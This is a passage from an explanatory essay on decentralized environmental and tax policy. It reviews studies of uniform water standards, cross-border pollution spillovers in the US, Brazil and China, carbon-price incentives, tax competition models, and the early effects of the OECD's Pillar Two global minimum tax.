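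Uniformity also probably did not cause the damage. For nearly every system, the best choice was no treatment at all. A uniform decision not to treat this contaminant would have cost only about $200,000 a year, because the one large system would have missed a gain of $2 per household. The mistake was to propose a limit that was too strict for almost everyone. A uniform standard can also be harmless when everyone should meet it. Dinan and Tawil expected the EPA's proposed limit for radon, another radioactive contaminant, to benefit every system, including small ones.

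Uniform rules do the most harm where some towns should treat their water and others should not. The arsenic rule seems to be such a case, because it cost hundreds of times as much per household in very small districts as in New York City. Oates notes in Resources, the institute's magazine, that many large districts already met the new limit. The small ones could have done far more for their residents' health by spending the same money on more frequent mammograms or colon screening.

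For some contaminants, nobody knows enough to say whether a uniform standard does harm. The EPA expected a proposed rule on disinfection by-products to cost $2.6 billion. Its estimates of the cost of preventing one case of cancer ranged from $512,000 to $12.8 billion.

### Uniform prices and uniform standards

The air and water studies test different kinds of uniformity. Under a single price for sulphur dioxide, plants that can clean up cheaply do more than plants that can't, so the policy adapts to differences in cost even though it ignores differences in harm. A single standard for drinking water requires the same purity of a village and a city, however much more the village has to pay. A uniform policy looks so much better for air than for water partly because the air policy is less uniform. The uniform policy in Oates's theorem gives everyone the same quantity of a public good, so it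 is closer to the water standard.

In principle, a national agency could set its water standard by price too, or excuse small systems. American law has allowed exceptions since 1986, but Dinan and Tawil report that between January 1990 and March 1994 the authorities granted only 15 exemptions and no variances (another kind of exception). The rules covered about 200,000 public water systems. States found it expensive to set up a programme for granting exceptions and worried about how the public would react to excusing some towns. This supports Oates's view that central governments find it hard to treat places differently.

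A central government can also fail to correct spillovers, as happened with ozone. Ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of smog, drifts across state borders along with the gases that form it. The federal government set the same limit for ozone in the air everywhere. The further an area's own air exceeded the limit, the more the government required of that area, largely regardless of the harm its pollution did downwind. An area with clean air could therefore go on polluting its neighbours, while places downwind paid for expensive controls.

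Congress tried to correct this in 1990 by creating a commission for the north-eastern states, but it covered too small a region. According to Oates, the most cost-effective cuts in nitrogen oxides were in states outside the region, where they cost less than a tenth as much. A larger group of states later agreed on a system that gave each state a total emissions allowance and let polluters trade permits across state borders.

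### Ideal governments and real ones

In Banzhaf and Chupp's simulations, governments always choose the best policy open to them, and states count every harm to their own residents but none to outsiders. Real states do free-ride, as Sigman found for American rivers in *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies* (2005), but perhaps less completely. They may also neglect their own residents. In the 1960s, when states and towns were mostly responsible for drinking water, the United States had 130 outbreaks of waterborne disease, and a federal survey in 1969 criticized how they supervised the water supply. Yet national standards did not prevent an outbreak in Milwaukee in 1993 that killed 104 people.

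The simulated central government also sets a much better price than the real one did. In the years before the study, a federal permit to release a ton of sulphur dioxide sold for between $100 and $1,600, far below the ideal $3,912. At the lower end of that range, the national price was less than the $837 that Illinois would have chosen for its own benefit alone. Banzhaf and Chupp acknowledge that critics could accuse them of the "nirvana fallacy", judging a real arrangement against an ideal one. Their 0.2 percent is the loss from having to set a single price, assuming the government chooses the best one.

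Tailoring the price to each location is worth more when the uniform price is too low. Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn estimated that varying the price by location, while keeping total emissions at their actual level, would gain $300 million to $900 million a year. Their estimate is higher than Banzhaf and Chupp's $114 million partly because they let prices vary between plants in the same state. Both estimates are small compared with the gain from raising the price everywhere.

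Holland, Mansur and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern for electric cars. In *Are There Environmental Benefits from Driving Electric Vehicles?*, they estimated the best purchase subsidy in each state, given how polluting the electricity is. The results ranged from a subsidy of $2,785 in California to a tax of $4,964 in North Dakota. They also found that 90 percent of the local environmental harm from driving an electric car in one state falls on other states. A state may therefore subsidize electric cars that do more harm than good overall, because its own residents breathe cleaner air.

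Despite these differences, an earlier version of the study, *Environmental Benefits from Driving Electric Vehicles?* (2015), found that varying the subsidy by place would reduce the losses only modestly. But the uniform federal subsidy of $7,500 then in force did more harm than no subsidy. As with sulphur dioxide, getting the general level right mattered more than adjusting it to each place.

The simulations also omit one of the main advantages of decentralization, that governments can learn from each other's experiments. Oates doubts that the United States would have introduced national trading in sulphur permits in 1990 if several states had not tried similar schemes in the 1970s and 1980s. The near-perfect central policy in the simulation may therefore depend partly on what local governments tried earlier.

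Sulphur dioxide is also a weak test of Oates's point about local preferences. In the simulation, harm per ton varies with the wind and with the number and ages of people downwind, but a death has the same value in Wyoming as in New York. Banzhaf and Chupp relaxed this assumption only by letting the value of a life rise with a state's average income. That slightly increased the advantage of the uniform price, because poorer states tend to be upwind of richer ones, so the harm they ignore is larger.

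But people in two equally rich states may still disagree about how much cheap electricity to give up for cleaner air. For sulphur dioxide, this would probably change the result little, because smoke from one state reaches many others. The right price for it is therefore based on what residents of all those states would pay, and strong and weak preferences partly cancel out. When a service affects only one town, there is no such averaging, so differences in preferences between towns count fully against a uniform policy.

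## Field studies of pollution that crosses borders

In the simulation by Banzhaf and Chupp, states lose nearly a third of the possible benefit because they ignore all harm to outsiders. Field studies are needed to show whether real governments behave this way. The most convincing ones track the same place as the authority over it changes. Simply comparing places near borders with places further inland is not enough, because many borders follow large rivers, which attract cities, factories and power plants.

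### Rivers that change hands

Under the US Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory or sewage works needs a permit that limits what it may release. The EPA issues these permits until it authorizes a state to take over, and states took over in different years. Sigman's *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies* used these dates to test for free-riding. Sigman took data from 501 river stations between 1973 and 1995 and combined five common pollutants into an index, several of them mainly from sewage, animal waste or fertilizer. The study compared each station with itself over time, so a permanent feature such as a nearby city could not explain the result.

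Once a state ran its own permits, water quality downstream of its border was about 4 percent lower, while water quality inside the state did not clearly change. Free-riding would produce this pattern. But Sigman also expected water quality within the state to worsen as a river approached the border, and found no sign of this.

Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, could study changing county borders because Brazil often draws new ones. The number of Brazilian counties rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000, as districts broke away to govern themselves. After a split, a stretch of river that used to run through the middle of a county may lie just upstream of a new border, and the same people downstream now vote for a different mayor.

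Lipscomb and Mobarak used 5,989 measurements of biochemical oxygen demand from 372 pairs of neighbouring stations. Biochemical oxygen demand is the oxygen that bacteria use up as they break down waste, and it is a good indicator of sewage. It rose by 1.5 to 3 percent for every kilometre that the county's downstream border came closer to a station, and by about 3 percent for each extra border between two stations. A typical new border added one crossing and moved the downstream border from 6 km below a station to 3 km. Together these changes raised pollution by about 9 percent, which brought the average station close to the level at which water becomes unacceptable for recreation.

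Brazilian counties control zoning, so they can allow settlements without sewers to grow at their downstream end. Satellite images fit this explanation, showing that after a county split, night-time lights grew slightly faster along the river just upstream of the new border. Pollutants from soil erosion, which a mayor can hardly concentrate at one end of the county, showed no consistent pattern.

Counties do not split at random, and new borders might appear where the water is already getting dirtier. Lipscomb and Mobarak checked this by treating each split as if it had happened earlier than it did. Pollution did not rise towards the future borders, which is good evidence that the real borders mattered. The check is less decisive for the number of crossings. Each imaginary crossing came with a rise of about 2 percent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the 3 percent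 for real crossings.

China provides the opposite case. *The Environmental and Economic Consequences of Internalizing Border Spillovers*, a seminar paper hosted by the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), covers more than 3,000 mergers of Chinese townships between 2002 and 2008. When a merger put a polluting firm in the middle of a township instead of at its edge, the firm received smaller subsidies and paid higher taxes. Its emissions and productivity both fell. Land prices rose near the former borders, so residents there seem to have gained.

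### Enforcement near the border

Water pollution can reveal a problem upstream, but not what the government did. In *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation*, Grant and Langpap (2026) also looked at enforcement. State agencies took 37 to 39 percent fewer formal actions against large polluters near the places where streams leave a state than elsewhere. Rural counties on those borders also had 8 to 10 percent fewer contracts that pay farmers to protect land and water.

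The water within 50 miles of the exit was also worse, with 3 to 4 percent less of the dissolved oxygen that fish and other aquatic life need. The measurements came from randomly chosen sites, so the result does not depend on where agencies prefer to put their monitors. But because state borders do not move, Grant and Langpap could not compare the same site under different borders, as Lipscomb and Mobarak did. Some of the difference may therefore come from geography.

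The two American studies' estimates of the cost differ widely. Sigman valued the damage downstream at $17 million in 1983, far less than the estimated $11 billion a year in benefits from the whole Clean Water Act. Grant and Langpap estimated $372 million to $476 million in 2019 dollars. Sigman counted only the change that came with state permits, whereas Grant and Langpap counted the whole difference between border and interior. Their method is also rough. Because 37 percent of their measurements came from near an exit, they assumed that 37 percent of American households bore the loss.

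Local environmental groups offset part of the decline in dissolved oxygen near state borders. They often organize around a river rather than a state, and many test the water, report violations or sue. Downstream residents can't vote in the upstream state, but they can pay for a lawyer there. In a typical year, growth in the number of groups offset about 3 percent of the decline, and growth in their total spending offset about 8 percent. Groups based in the downstream state seemed to help the water on the upstream side somewhat more than groups based in the upstream state did, though the estimates are imprecise.

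### Where polluters build

Governments and firms can also send pollution across borders by choosing where to build. In *Downwind and Out*, Morehouse and Rubin found that 57 percent of American coal-fired generating units stood within 5 km of a county border and 25 percent within 5 km of a state border. Much of this may be because coal plants need water and rivers form many borders. But the builder can often choose either bank, and the wind may carry the smoke out of the county from only one.

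Morehouse and Rubin therefore compared the areas of the home county or state that lay downwind and upwind of each plant. If wind played no part in the choice of site, about half of the plants would have the smaller area downwind. The actual share was 55 to 64 percent. The tendency was weaker among natural-gas plants, which need similar sites but emit far less of these pollutants.

By chance alone, about half of the plants would have ended up at sites with less home territory downwind, so the 55 to 64 percent found at such sites did not necessarily all choose them to export smoke. If every plant that considered the wind chose such a site, and the rest did so half the time, then 10 to 28 percent of plants considered the wind.

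The sites also do not show who chose them, because the company and the county both want the smoke to miss the county's own monitors. If a county's air breaks federal limits, its firms may have to install expensive equipment and new plants may not be able to open. Morehouse and Rubin report a related result by James Monogan, David Konisky and Neal Woods, who found that large industrial polluters are closer to their state's downwind border than facilities with lower emissions.

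Placing coal plants near borders may add little to the harm they cause. More than 95 percent of the fine particles from an average coal plant leave the county within six hours, and at least half of emissions leave the state within twelve, so a plant in the middle of its county would also send most of its smoke elsewhere. The siting studies are therefore better evidence of why plants are placed near borders than of how much damage the placement does.

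### A service with spillovers and one without

Hatfield and Kosec (2019), in *Local Environmental Quality and Interjurisdictional Spillovers*, compared American metropolitan areas with many and few local governments, using natural features of the land to isolate the effect of the number of governments. Areas with more governments had dirtier air and more of the toxic pollutants that cause cancer and respiratory disease, but their drinking water was no different. The drinking water result suggests that the extra pollution isn't simply due to small governments having less money or expertise, which should also worsen services that affect only their own residents.

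This is close to a direct test of the distinction in Oates's theorem. Dividing a city among more councils did measurable harm only where pollution crosses council borders. An earlier version of the study, *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers*, estimated that the extra air pollution lowered house prices by at least 3 percent. That estimate covers only the effect of pollution. House prices also reflect how well councils provide everything else, so the estimate does not show whether residents would be better off with fewer councils.

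### The Reagan years

In the 1980s, President Ronald Reagan returned many environmental responsibilities to the states and cut federal aid for them. List and Gerking (2000), in *Regulatory Federalism and Environmental Protection in the United States*, found no decline in the American environment during this period, though one would be expected if free-riding were the main effect of decentralization. They looked for changes in environmental quality and pollution-control spending that all states shared in a given year. According to Oates, most of these changes during Reagan's presidency were either too small to detect or toward a cleaner environment.

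Other studies from the period had similar results. Daniel Millimet found that industry spent more on pollution control under Reagan and his successor than expected from earlier patterns. Millimet and Per Fredriksson found that states spent more when their neighbours became stricter, but did not spend less when their neighbours were lax.

These studies tested for a race to the bottom, in which states weaken their standards to attract firms. Revesz (1996), in *Federalism and Interstate Environmental Externalities*, explains why spillovers are a separate problem. A state can insist on clean air at home and still encourage its power plants to build tall chimneys near the downwind border, so its neighbours breathe the smoke even without a race to the bottom. Conversely, a state with dirty air that never leaves its territory harms no outsiders.

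Free-riding can also be too small to show up in a national average. In Sigman's data, just under half of the observations came from stations downstream of a state border. If every state upstream of those stations had taken over its permits at once, a 4 percent decline in water quality there would have lowered the average for all stations by about 2 percent. Over the same period, water quality was improving everywhere by about half a percent a year, so four years of that trend would have offset the decline in the average.

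List and Gerking's method cannot separate the effect of Reagan's policy from the effects of other changes that all states shared in the same year, such as a recession or cleaner technology. Their result is good evidence against a collapse in state regulation, but weaker evidence that decentralization did no harm at all.

### What a border comparison leaves out

A border comparison can reveal free-riding, but free-riding doesn't always increase total harm. Suppose a county can put a sewage outlet at either end of its stretch of river. At the upstream end, the sewage does $100,000 of harm to the county's residents and, after the river has diluted it, $20,000 to people in the next county. At the downstream end, it does $10,000 of harm at home and $90,000 next door. The county will choose the downstream end because that harms its own residents less, and total harm will be $100,000 instead of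 $120,000. If many more people lived next door and the harm there were $130,000, the same choice would raise the total to $140,000, even though a monitor at the border would record the same pollution.

Free-riding also doesn't prove that a central authority would do better. The 4 percent decline that Sigman found suggests that the EPA protected downstream states better than upstream states did when they issued the permits. But states may have fitted their permits to local conditions better than the EPA did, and Sigman did not measure that gain. Even a modest gain could outweigh the environmental cost of only $17 million, though that figure leaves out anything downstream states spent on extra treatment. Sigman adds that the Clean Water Act may require more cleanup than is worthwhile. If so, some free-riding could be a net benefit, because it reduces excessive spending.

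Border comparisons also miss pollution that travels a long way, and therefore work best for spillovers between close neighbours. Sewage does most of its harm close to where it enters a river, so a county's neglect shows up near the border. Smoke from a tall chimney may come down hundreds of kilometres away, and the air just inside the border may be no worse than the air just outside it.

### Federal laws that left the problem in place

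The US Clean Air Act gave the federal government power over pollution that crosses state lines. Revesz argued in 1996 that the act had failed to control this pollution and might have made it worse. A state can meet the act's national air-quality standards with taller chimneys, which carry the smoke away before it reaches the ground. Congress restricted the practice in 1977, but Morehouse and Rubin report that the country still has nearly 300 chimneys at least 500 feet tall. Federal limits on individual plants do not solve the problem, because a state can allow more plants and put them near the border.

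In 1977 Congress also added two provisions to protect downwind states. Revesz found that no downwind state had successfully used them to restrict pollution from upwind. One reason was that the EPA and the courts considered only cases in which the downwind state's air broke a federal standard. The annual limit for sulphur dioxide was 80 micrograms per cubic metre. Suppose a state's own sources produce 50 and its upwind neighbour adds 25. The state has no claim because the total of 75 is under the limit, but its new industry can add only 5 micrograms instead of 30.

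Revesz proposed tradable permits based on how much a plant worsens the air in a given downwind area. A plant whose smoke mostly blew elsewhere could emit more tons per permit than one directly upwind. In 2011 the EPA adopted a simpler trading scheme for 27 states, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule. Disputes continued, and in 2019 New York and five other states sued the EPA over ozone from upwind states.

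Federal control of water pollution had a different weakness, because the central government set the standards but left most of the work to states that had a reason to neglect their neighbours. States carried out 81 percent of inspections under the Clean Water Act in 1995, and permits for sewage works of similar size differed by several orders of magnitude. Arkansas considered some federal limits too strict and refused to apply them to its towns' sewage works. According to Sigman, the EPA's regional office said it could respond only by taking back the whole permit programme, which it called "an unrealistic option".

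These are failures of particular laws, and a central authority that measured harm across borders and enforced its own rules might avoid them. Changing the incentives of local officials seems to have worked in China, where research cited by Grant and Langpap found that making upstream officials more accountable reduced pollution at provincial borders.

### Agreements between neighbours

Governments that share a river can also create a joint authority. Oates points out that this is harder when pollution flows only one way. Two towns on opposite sides of a lake both gain if they agree to release less, but an upstream town will want payment for doing so.

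Joint efforts to control such pollution have had mixed results. Four states and the federal government set up a commission for the Delaware River in 1961 and gave it broad powers, but its members kept defending their own interests. The governments that agreed in 1987 to clean up Chesapeake Bay did better, and in 2001 Oates cited visible improvements in the water.

Brazil has encouraged river-basin committees, in which counties negotiate with each other, the state and water users. Lipscomb and Mobarak found that pollution rose by about 2.1 percent for each kilometre closer to the border where the river leaves a county if no committee was operating, and by about 0.3 percent if one was. But only 23 monitoring stations had a committee during the study, and the difference is estimated too imprecisely to rule out chance.

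### The climate

A border comparison would find nothing for carbon dioxide, because its concentration is much the same on both sides. Yet its spillovers are larger than those of any pollutant in the field studies, because a ton does the same harm wherever a country releases it, and nearly all of that harm falls on other countries.

In 2023 the EPA estimated that a ton of carbon dioxide does about $190 of harm worldwide. A government that counted only the harm to its own residents would charge its country's share of that amount. A rough way to estimate the share is to assume that climate damage is proportional to the size of a country's economy.

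The formula for the loss from a wrong price applies to such charges. Let *s* be the share of the harm that falls at home, and suppose that each $1 rise in the price removes the same number of tons. A country that acts only for itself then makes a fraction *s* of the worthwhile cuts and loses a fraction (1 − *s*)² of the possible gain. The table uses rounded shares of the world economy in 2025.

| Country or bloc | Share of harm at home | Charge per ton | Possible gain lost |
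|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | $48 | 56% |
| European Union | 17% | $32 | 69% |
| China | 17% | $32 | 69% |
| India | 4% | $8 | 92% |
| Sweden | 0.5% | $1 | 99% |

Sweden acting alone would have almost no selfish reason to cut emissions, but the European Union, to which it belongs, has a reason to charge $32. The bloc works like the middle tier between town and nation, except that no larger tier exists and the bloc covers only a sixth of the harm.

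The damage a country suffers from warming depends on its climate as well as its wealth. Katharine Ricke and colleagues (2018), in *Country-level Social Cost of Carbon*, estimated that India bears about 21 percent of the worldwide harm from carbon emissions, the United States about 11 percent and China about 6 percent. India therefore has far more reason to act than the size of its economy suggests. They also found that cold countries such as Russia and Canada might gain from some warming, in which case Russia would have no reason of its own to act.

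Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay for Itself?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion for large economies. They relate economic output to changes in global temperature, where most earlier work used local temperature, and find much greater damage. By their estimate, a ton of carbon dioxide causes more than $200 of domestic harm in the United States, and about as much in the European Union. Many ways of cutting emissions cost less than that, so either could gain by making those cuts even if no other country did anything. The estimate depends on a single worldwide temperature record, which gives it far fewer independent observations than a comparison of many countries. Even if it is right, small countries would gain little by acting alone. If the worldwide harm were $1,000 a ton, Sweden's share would be about $5.

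Governments do not always ignore outsiders as completely as the models assume. Sweden, for example, taxes carbon dioxide from motor fuels and heating at more than $100 a ton. Its voters may care about people abroad or hope that other countries will follow, and the tax also raises revenue. But few countries charge as much as Sweden, and global emissions remain far above what they would be if every country charged $190 a ton.

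Carbon dioxide is also the case in which a uniform price does the least harm, because a ton does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Countries would still disagree about how high the price should be and who should bear the cost, since the same price burdens a poor household more than a rich one. Payments between countries could ease that burden without changing the price. By contrast, each country can decide for itself how to protect against the effects of warming, since a sea wall, for example, protects only the coast behind it.

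## Tax competition and what a common tax authority would change

Tax rates can also cause spillovers. When a jurisdiction raises its tax on capital, some of the capital moves to other jurisdictions, which can then tax it. The government that raised the tax counts the capital it lost but ignores what the others gained. It therefore overestimates the cost of funding public services, and services everywhere may be worse than people want. This is the main argument against tax competition, in which jurisdictions set taxes to attract or keep mobile capital, profits or people.

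### What a tax rise costs one town

Suppose businesses in a town own $1 billion of buildings and machinery, and the town taxes this capital at 2 percent a year, which raises $20 million. The council considers raising the rate to 2.02 percent, a 1 percent increase. If no capital moved, the town would collect $200,000 more. But some owners would invest elsewhere instead. Let ε be the percentage by which the tax base shrinks when the tax rate rises by 1 percent. If ε is 0.2, $2 million of capital leaves and the town loses about $40,000 of tax on it, so revenue rises by only about $160,000.

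Its residents still bear the full $200,000. In the standard model, capital must earn the same return after tax everywhere, so a small town can't make the owners accept less, and the tax comes out of local wages. Each extra dollar of revenue costs residents 200/160, or $1.25. In general,

local cost of one more dollar of revenue = 1 / (1 − ε).

A council that serves its residents well will therefore turn down a playground worth $1.20 to them for every dollar it costs. But the $2 million of capital has moved to other towns, which collect about $40,000 more if they charge similar rates. Agrawal and colleagues call this gain a fiscal externality. Across all the towns, revenue rises by $200,000 at a cost of $200,000, so the playground is worth building.

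A world tax authority would not have this problem, because capital would have nowhere else to go. If the total amount of capital is fixed, ε is zero for that authority, and a dollar of revenue costs a dollar. If people save less when the tax goes up, and ε is 0.05, a dollar of revenue would cost about $1.05. National governments can avoid competition between their own towns, but they still compete with other countries.

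### Local fit against capital flight

Brueckner (2004), in *Fiscal Decentralization with Distortionary Taxation*, weighed this loss against the benefit of local choice. The model has two groups of equal size, and one wants more public services than the other. Each group lives in its own towns, as in Tiebout's account. A person's welfare is

x + (20 ± δ) ln z,

where x is private spending, z is the amount of public services, and δ measures how far the two groups' tastes differ. Each town pays for its services with a tax on capital. The alternative is a national government that charges one tax rate everywhere and gives everyone 20 units of services, the average of what the two groups want.

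Much depends on how readily capital leaves. If the remaining capital becomes much more productive as the rest leaves, the outflow soon stops. Brueckner compared a case like this with one in which productivity hardly changes, so far more capital leaves. When tastes are identical, another dollar of revenue costs a town $1.40 in the first case (an ε of about 0.29) and $5 in the second (about 0.8). The table converts Brueckner's results into shares of income. A plus sign means people are better off under local choice.

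| Difference in tastes, δ | Capital slow to leave | Capital quick to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.4% | −16.6% |
| 6 | −0.8% | −16.9% |
| 12 | +1.1% | −18.2% |
| 19 | +7.2% | −24.7% |

Local choice is better when capital is slow to leave and tastes differ enough. At a δ of 19, fitting services to tastes is then worth about 15 percent of income, and tax competition costs about 8 percent. If capital leaves quickly, local choice is worse however much tastes differ. At the same δ, the high-demand towns want 39 units of services but supply only 2.5, because another dollar of revenue would cost them nearly $16. This second case is extreme. When tastes are identical, a 1 percent rise in the pre-tax return that capital must earn drives away 19 percent of a town's capital, compared with 1 percent in the first case.

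Local choice also does better when people want fewer public services, because tax rates are then lower and owners have less reason to move their capital. It does better with a few large jurisdictions too, because a tax rise in a large jurisdiction lowers the return on capital everywhere, so owners gain less by leaving. If a coin toss decides which group sets the national level of services, local choice does better than national choice in the first case for every difference in tastes shown in the table, but still does worse in the second.

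Like Oates, Brueckner assumed that a central government would provide the same services everywhere. A national government that charged one capital tax but gave each group the services it wanted would do better than local choice in every row of the table, although the low-demand group would pay for some of the other group's services. Towns could also keep their independence and tax something that cannot move, such as land. Brueckner notes that exempting the most mobile tax bases from local taxation would strengthen the case for decentralization.

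### Competition as a restraint on government

Brueckner assumes that towns spend money as their residents would wish. In *The Power to Tax* (1980), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan instead expected a government to collect as much as it could, because elections are infrequent, few voters follow the budget, and officials gain from having more to spend. Written limits on taxation are hard to enforce against the government that interprets them, but competition needs no enforcement because taxpayers can leave. On this view, an agreement between governments to keep taxes up is a cartel, and much of the spending that competition prevents would not be worth its cost.

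Brueckner's case of quick-moving capital shows how much this could matter. Output in this case is 97.5 units per person, and the table gives the tax governments would collect if everyone had the same tastes.

| What the government wants | Competing towns | One national government |
|---|---|---|
| The best result for residents | 4 | 20 |
| As much revenue as possible | 5 | 95 |

Competition deprives people of 16 units of worthwhile services if governments are good, but saves them from losing nearly everything they produce if governments are greedy. No real government could take 95 units for long, since people would stop investing, but the example shows why someone who distrusts governments might accept substantial underfunding in exchange for protection. The protection depends on capital being able to leave. In Brueckner's other case, greedy towns would collect 50 units, the same as a greedy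 national government.

Both views predict that competition lowers taxes, so a fall in tax rates cannot show which is right. Comparing the size of governments cannot show this either, because Brennan and Buchanan predicted that countries with more decentralized taxation would have smaller governments, and the critics of tax competition would have predicted the same. Oates found no clear relationship between decentralization and government size in 1985.

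A better test would measure the value of what extra revenue buys. Suppose a common rule raises taxes by $1,000 per household in some towns and not in others. If the money pays for services worth $1,200 to each household, house prices in the towns under the rule should rise relative to the rest, because people should be willing to pay more to live there. If the money goes on unnecessary staff, prices there should fall. The result could well differ between countries, since some governments spend much better than others.

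### How governments respond to each other

In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano used tax rates in 21 OECD countries from 1982 to 1999 to estimate how strongly countries compete. When the average rate in the other countries fell by one percentage point, a country tended to cut its own by about 0.7 points. If something made every country want a rate one point lower, each would also respond to the others' cuts, and rates would eventually fall by 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points.

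Countries may also cut taxes together because they face the same recession or adopt the same ideas. Devereux and colleagues found the response mainly among countries without capital controls, which fits competition better than imitation. But the usual statistical method may overstate such responses. Teemu Lyytikäinen (2012) studied an increase in Finland's legal minimum for local property taxes, which forced some municipalities to raise their rates. Their neighbours did not respond, although the usual method, applied to the same municipalities, would have indicated a strong response. Buildings can't move to the next town, however, so competition over property taxes may be unusually weak.

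The long fall in corporate tax rates has stopped, at least for now. *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) reports that the average rate in OECD countries fell from over 47 percent in the early 1980s to 23.3 percent in 2021, then rose to 24.2 percent in 2025. The rise coincided with governments' agreement on a global minimum tax, but many of them also needed money after the pandemic.

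### Profits that move on paper

A company can often avoid a tax without moving any of its operations. If a subsidiary in a country with a 25 percent tax pays $100 to use a brand name the group has registered on an island with a 5 percent tax, the first country loses $25 and the island gains $5. The shareholders keep the other $20, minus accountants' fees. That $20 is a transfer, not a loss to the world as a whole. The harm comes from the resources used for avoidance, and from the services governments cut or the other taxes they raise to replace the lost revenue.

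Estimates of how much profit moves in this way differ. According to World Commerce Review's *Balancing profit shifting and investment*, surveys of firm-level studies suggest that reported profits fall by a little over 1 percent when the tax rate rises by one percentage point. By that estimate, a 20-point difference in tax rates would shift about a fifth of profits. Country-level estimates are much higher. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman compared profits with wages in foreign-owned and local firms, and estimated that in 2015 multinationals moved 36 percent of the profits they earned outside their home countries to tax havens.

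Part of the gap may come from companies that already shift all their profits. A subsidiary that reports no profit at a tax rate of 25 percent will also report none at 26 percent, so a study of responses to small tax changes will miss its profit shifting. World Commerce Review describes research from 2025 that accounts for such companies and helps reconcile the two sets of results.

Estimates of the lost revenue vary too. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns to end profit shifting, estimates in *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026) that countries could collect an extra $394 billion a year by ending it. Haufler and Kato (2024), in *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only*, modeled a more modest reform, a 15 percent minimum tax on large companies. They found that it would raise worldwide revenue by $136 billion a year and welfare by $83 billion,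 after counting the havens' losses.

### A minimum tax without a world authority

Brueckner's model suggests that a minimum tax rate might help both low-demand and high-demand towns, but do little for the high-demand towns, which competition hurts most. When capital moves slowly (δ = 12), low-demand towns charge a tax of 6.3 and high-demand towns charge 19.9. A minimum of 7 brings services in the low-demand towns to 7.9 units, close to the ideal of 8. High-demand towns still supply only 17 of the 32 units they want.

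In 2021 more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a minimum of this kind, which the OECD calls Pillar Two. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million and requires them to pay at least 15 percent in each country where they operate. Suppose a group reports €100 million of profit on an island that taxes it at 5 percent. An exemption based on its staff and physical assets there covers €20 million. The group owes a further 10 percent on the remaining €80 million, or €8 million.

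The rules offer that money to several governments in turn:

- The island can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
- If the island does not, the country where the group has its headquarters can, under the income inclusion rule.
- If neither does, other countries where the group operates can divide it between them, under the undertaxed profits rule.

Once enough other countries apply the rules, the island gains nothing by staying out, because the group pays the €8 million anyway and another country collects it. The agreement can work without a world authority because a country that remains a haven forgoes tax revenue, whereas every country would be tempted to break an ordinary promise to keep taxes up.

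Governments seem to respond to this incentive. Among 104 countries, Koch and colleagues found that a country was 7.7 percentage points more likely to have a domestic top-up tax when the share of its ten largest investor countries with an income inclusion rule was 10 percentage points higher. EU law may explain some of this, because it requires most member states to adopt the rules, both as investors and as recipients of investment.

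Adoption is still far from global. Koch and colleagues counted 33 jurisdictions with all three rules in 2026, 30 with only some of them, and 155 with none. The 33 are largely European, and the 155 include China, India and the United States. Of the 22 jurisdictions they class as tax havens, 14 have a domestic top-up tax, but the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands do not. Bermuda has introduced an ordinary corporate tax of 15 percent that applies only to large multinationals, which has much the same effect. Saudi Arabia will start a domestic top-up tax in January 2027, as Ata (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*.

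### The exception for American groups

The United States withdrew from the agreement in January 2025. According to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, the Trump administration objected to other countries taxing American income and threatened to retaliate. In January 2026, 147 countries and territories accepted a compromise called the "side-by-side" arrangement. Groups headquartered in the United States can now choose to be exempt from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, but they still have to pay other countries' domestic top-up taxes (RSM, *After the Side-by-Side Package*, 2026).

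The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. Loyens & Loeff's *The Impact of the G7's Pillar 2 Statement on U.S.-Parented Multinational Groups* explains that this tax combines a group's income from different countries, while the global rules test each country separately. If a group earns €100 million at a tax rate of 30 percent in one country and €100 million tax-free on an island, its average rate is 15 percent. That average meets a 15 percent minimum, but under the global rules the group would still owe up to €15 million on the island profits.

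An American group can therefore still benefit from a haven that has no domestic top-up tax. According to Bloomberg Government's *'Side by Side' Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two's Staying Power*, American groups make up nearly a quarter of all groups within the rules, and other countries may now set up parallel systems. Each exemption also weakens the pressure on havens. If American groups owe nothing elsewhere on the profits they book in a haven, the haven can attract them by charging nothing itself.

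### The first measured effects

*MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, a 2026 OECD study, compares multinationals just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it, before and after the rules began in 2024. The two groups are otherwise similar, so a difference that appears only after the rules began is probably due to the tax. The main result, as reported in Michel (2026), *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, is that effective tax rates rose by 1.7 percentage points. OECD (2026) reports no statistically significant fall in investment or employment in the first year.

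From these figures, the study estimated that the tax had raised €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, as Leigh Thomas reported for Reuters. That is less than the OECD had forecast. In *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (2024), Hugger and colleagues expected the tax to raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year and shifted profits to fall by about half. The OECD's newer model predicts that they will fall by 23 to 45 percent.

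| Estimate | Extra revenue, share of world corporate tax |
|---|---|
| Forecast made in 2023 | 9% |
| Forecast made in 2024 | 6.5% to 8.1% |
| Forecast made in 2026 | 3.2% to 5.4% |
| Estimate for 2024, the first year | 2.4% to 3.4% |

The first year was an incomplete test. Koch and colleagues count only 35 jurisdictions with a domestic top-up tax in 2024, compared with 62 in 2026, and none applied the undertaxed profits rule in 2024. But the exemption for American groups came later and may reduce revenue. The estimate also relies on companies near the threshold, and the largest multinationals may behave differently. It shows that companies paid more tax, which could happen even if they shifted as much profit as before.

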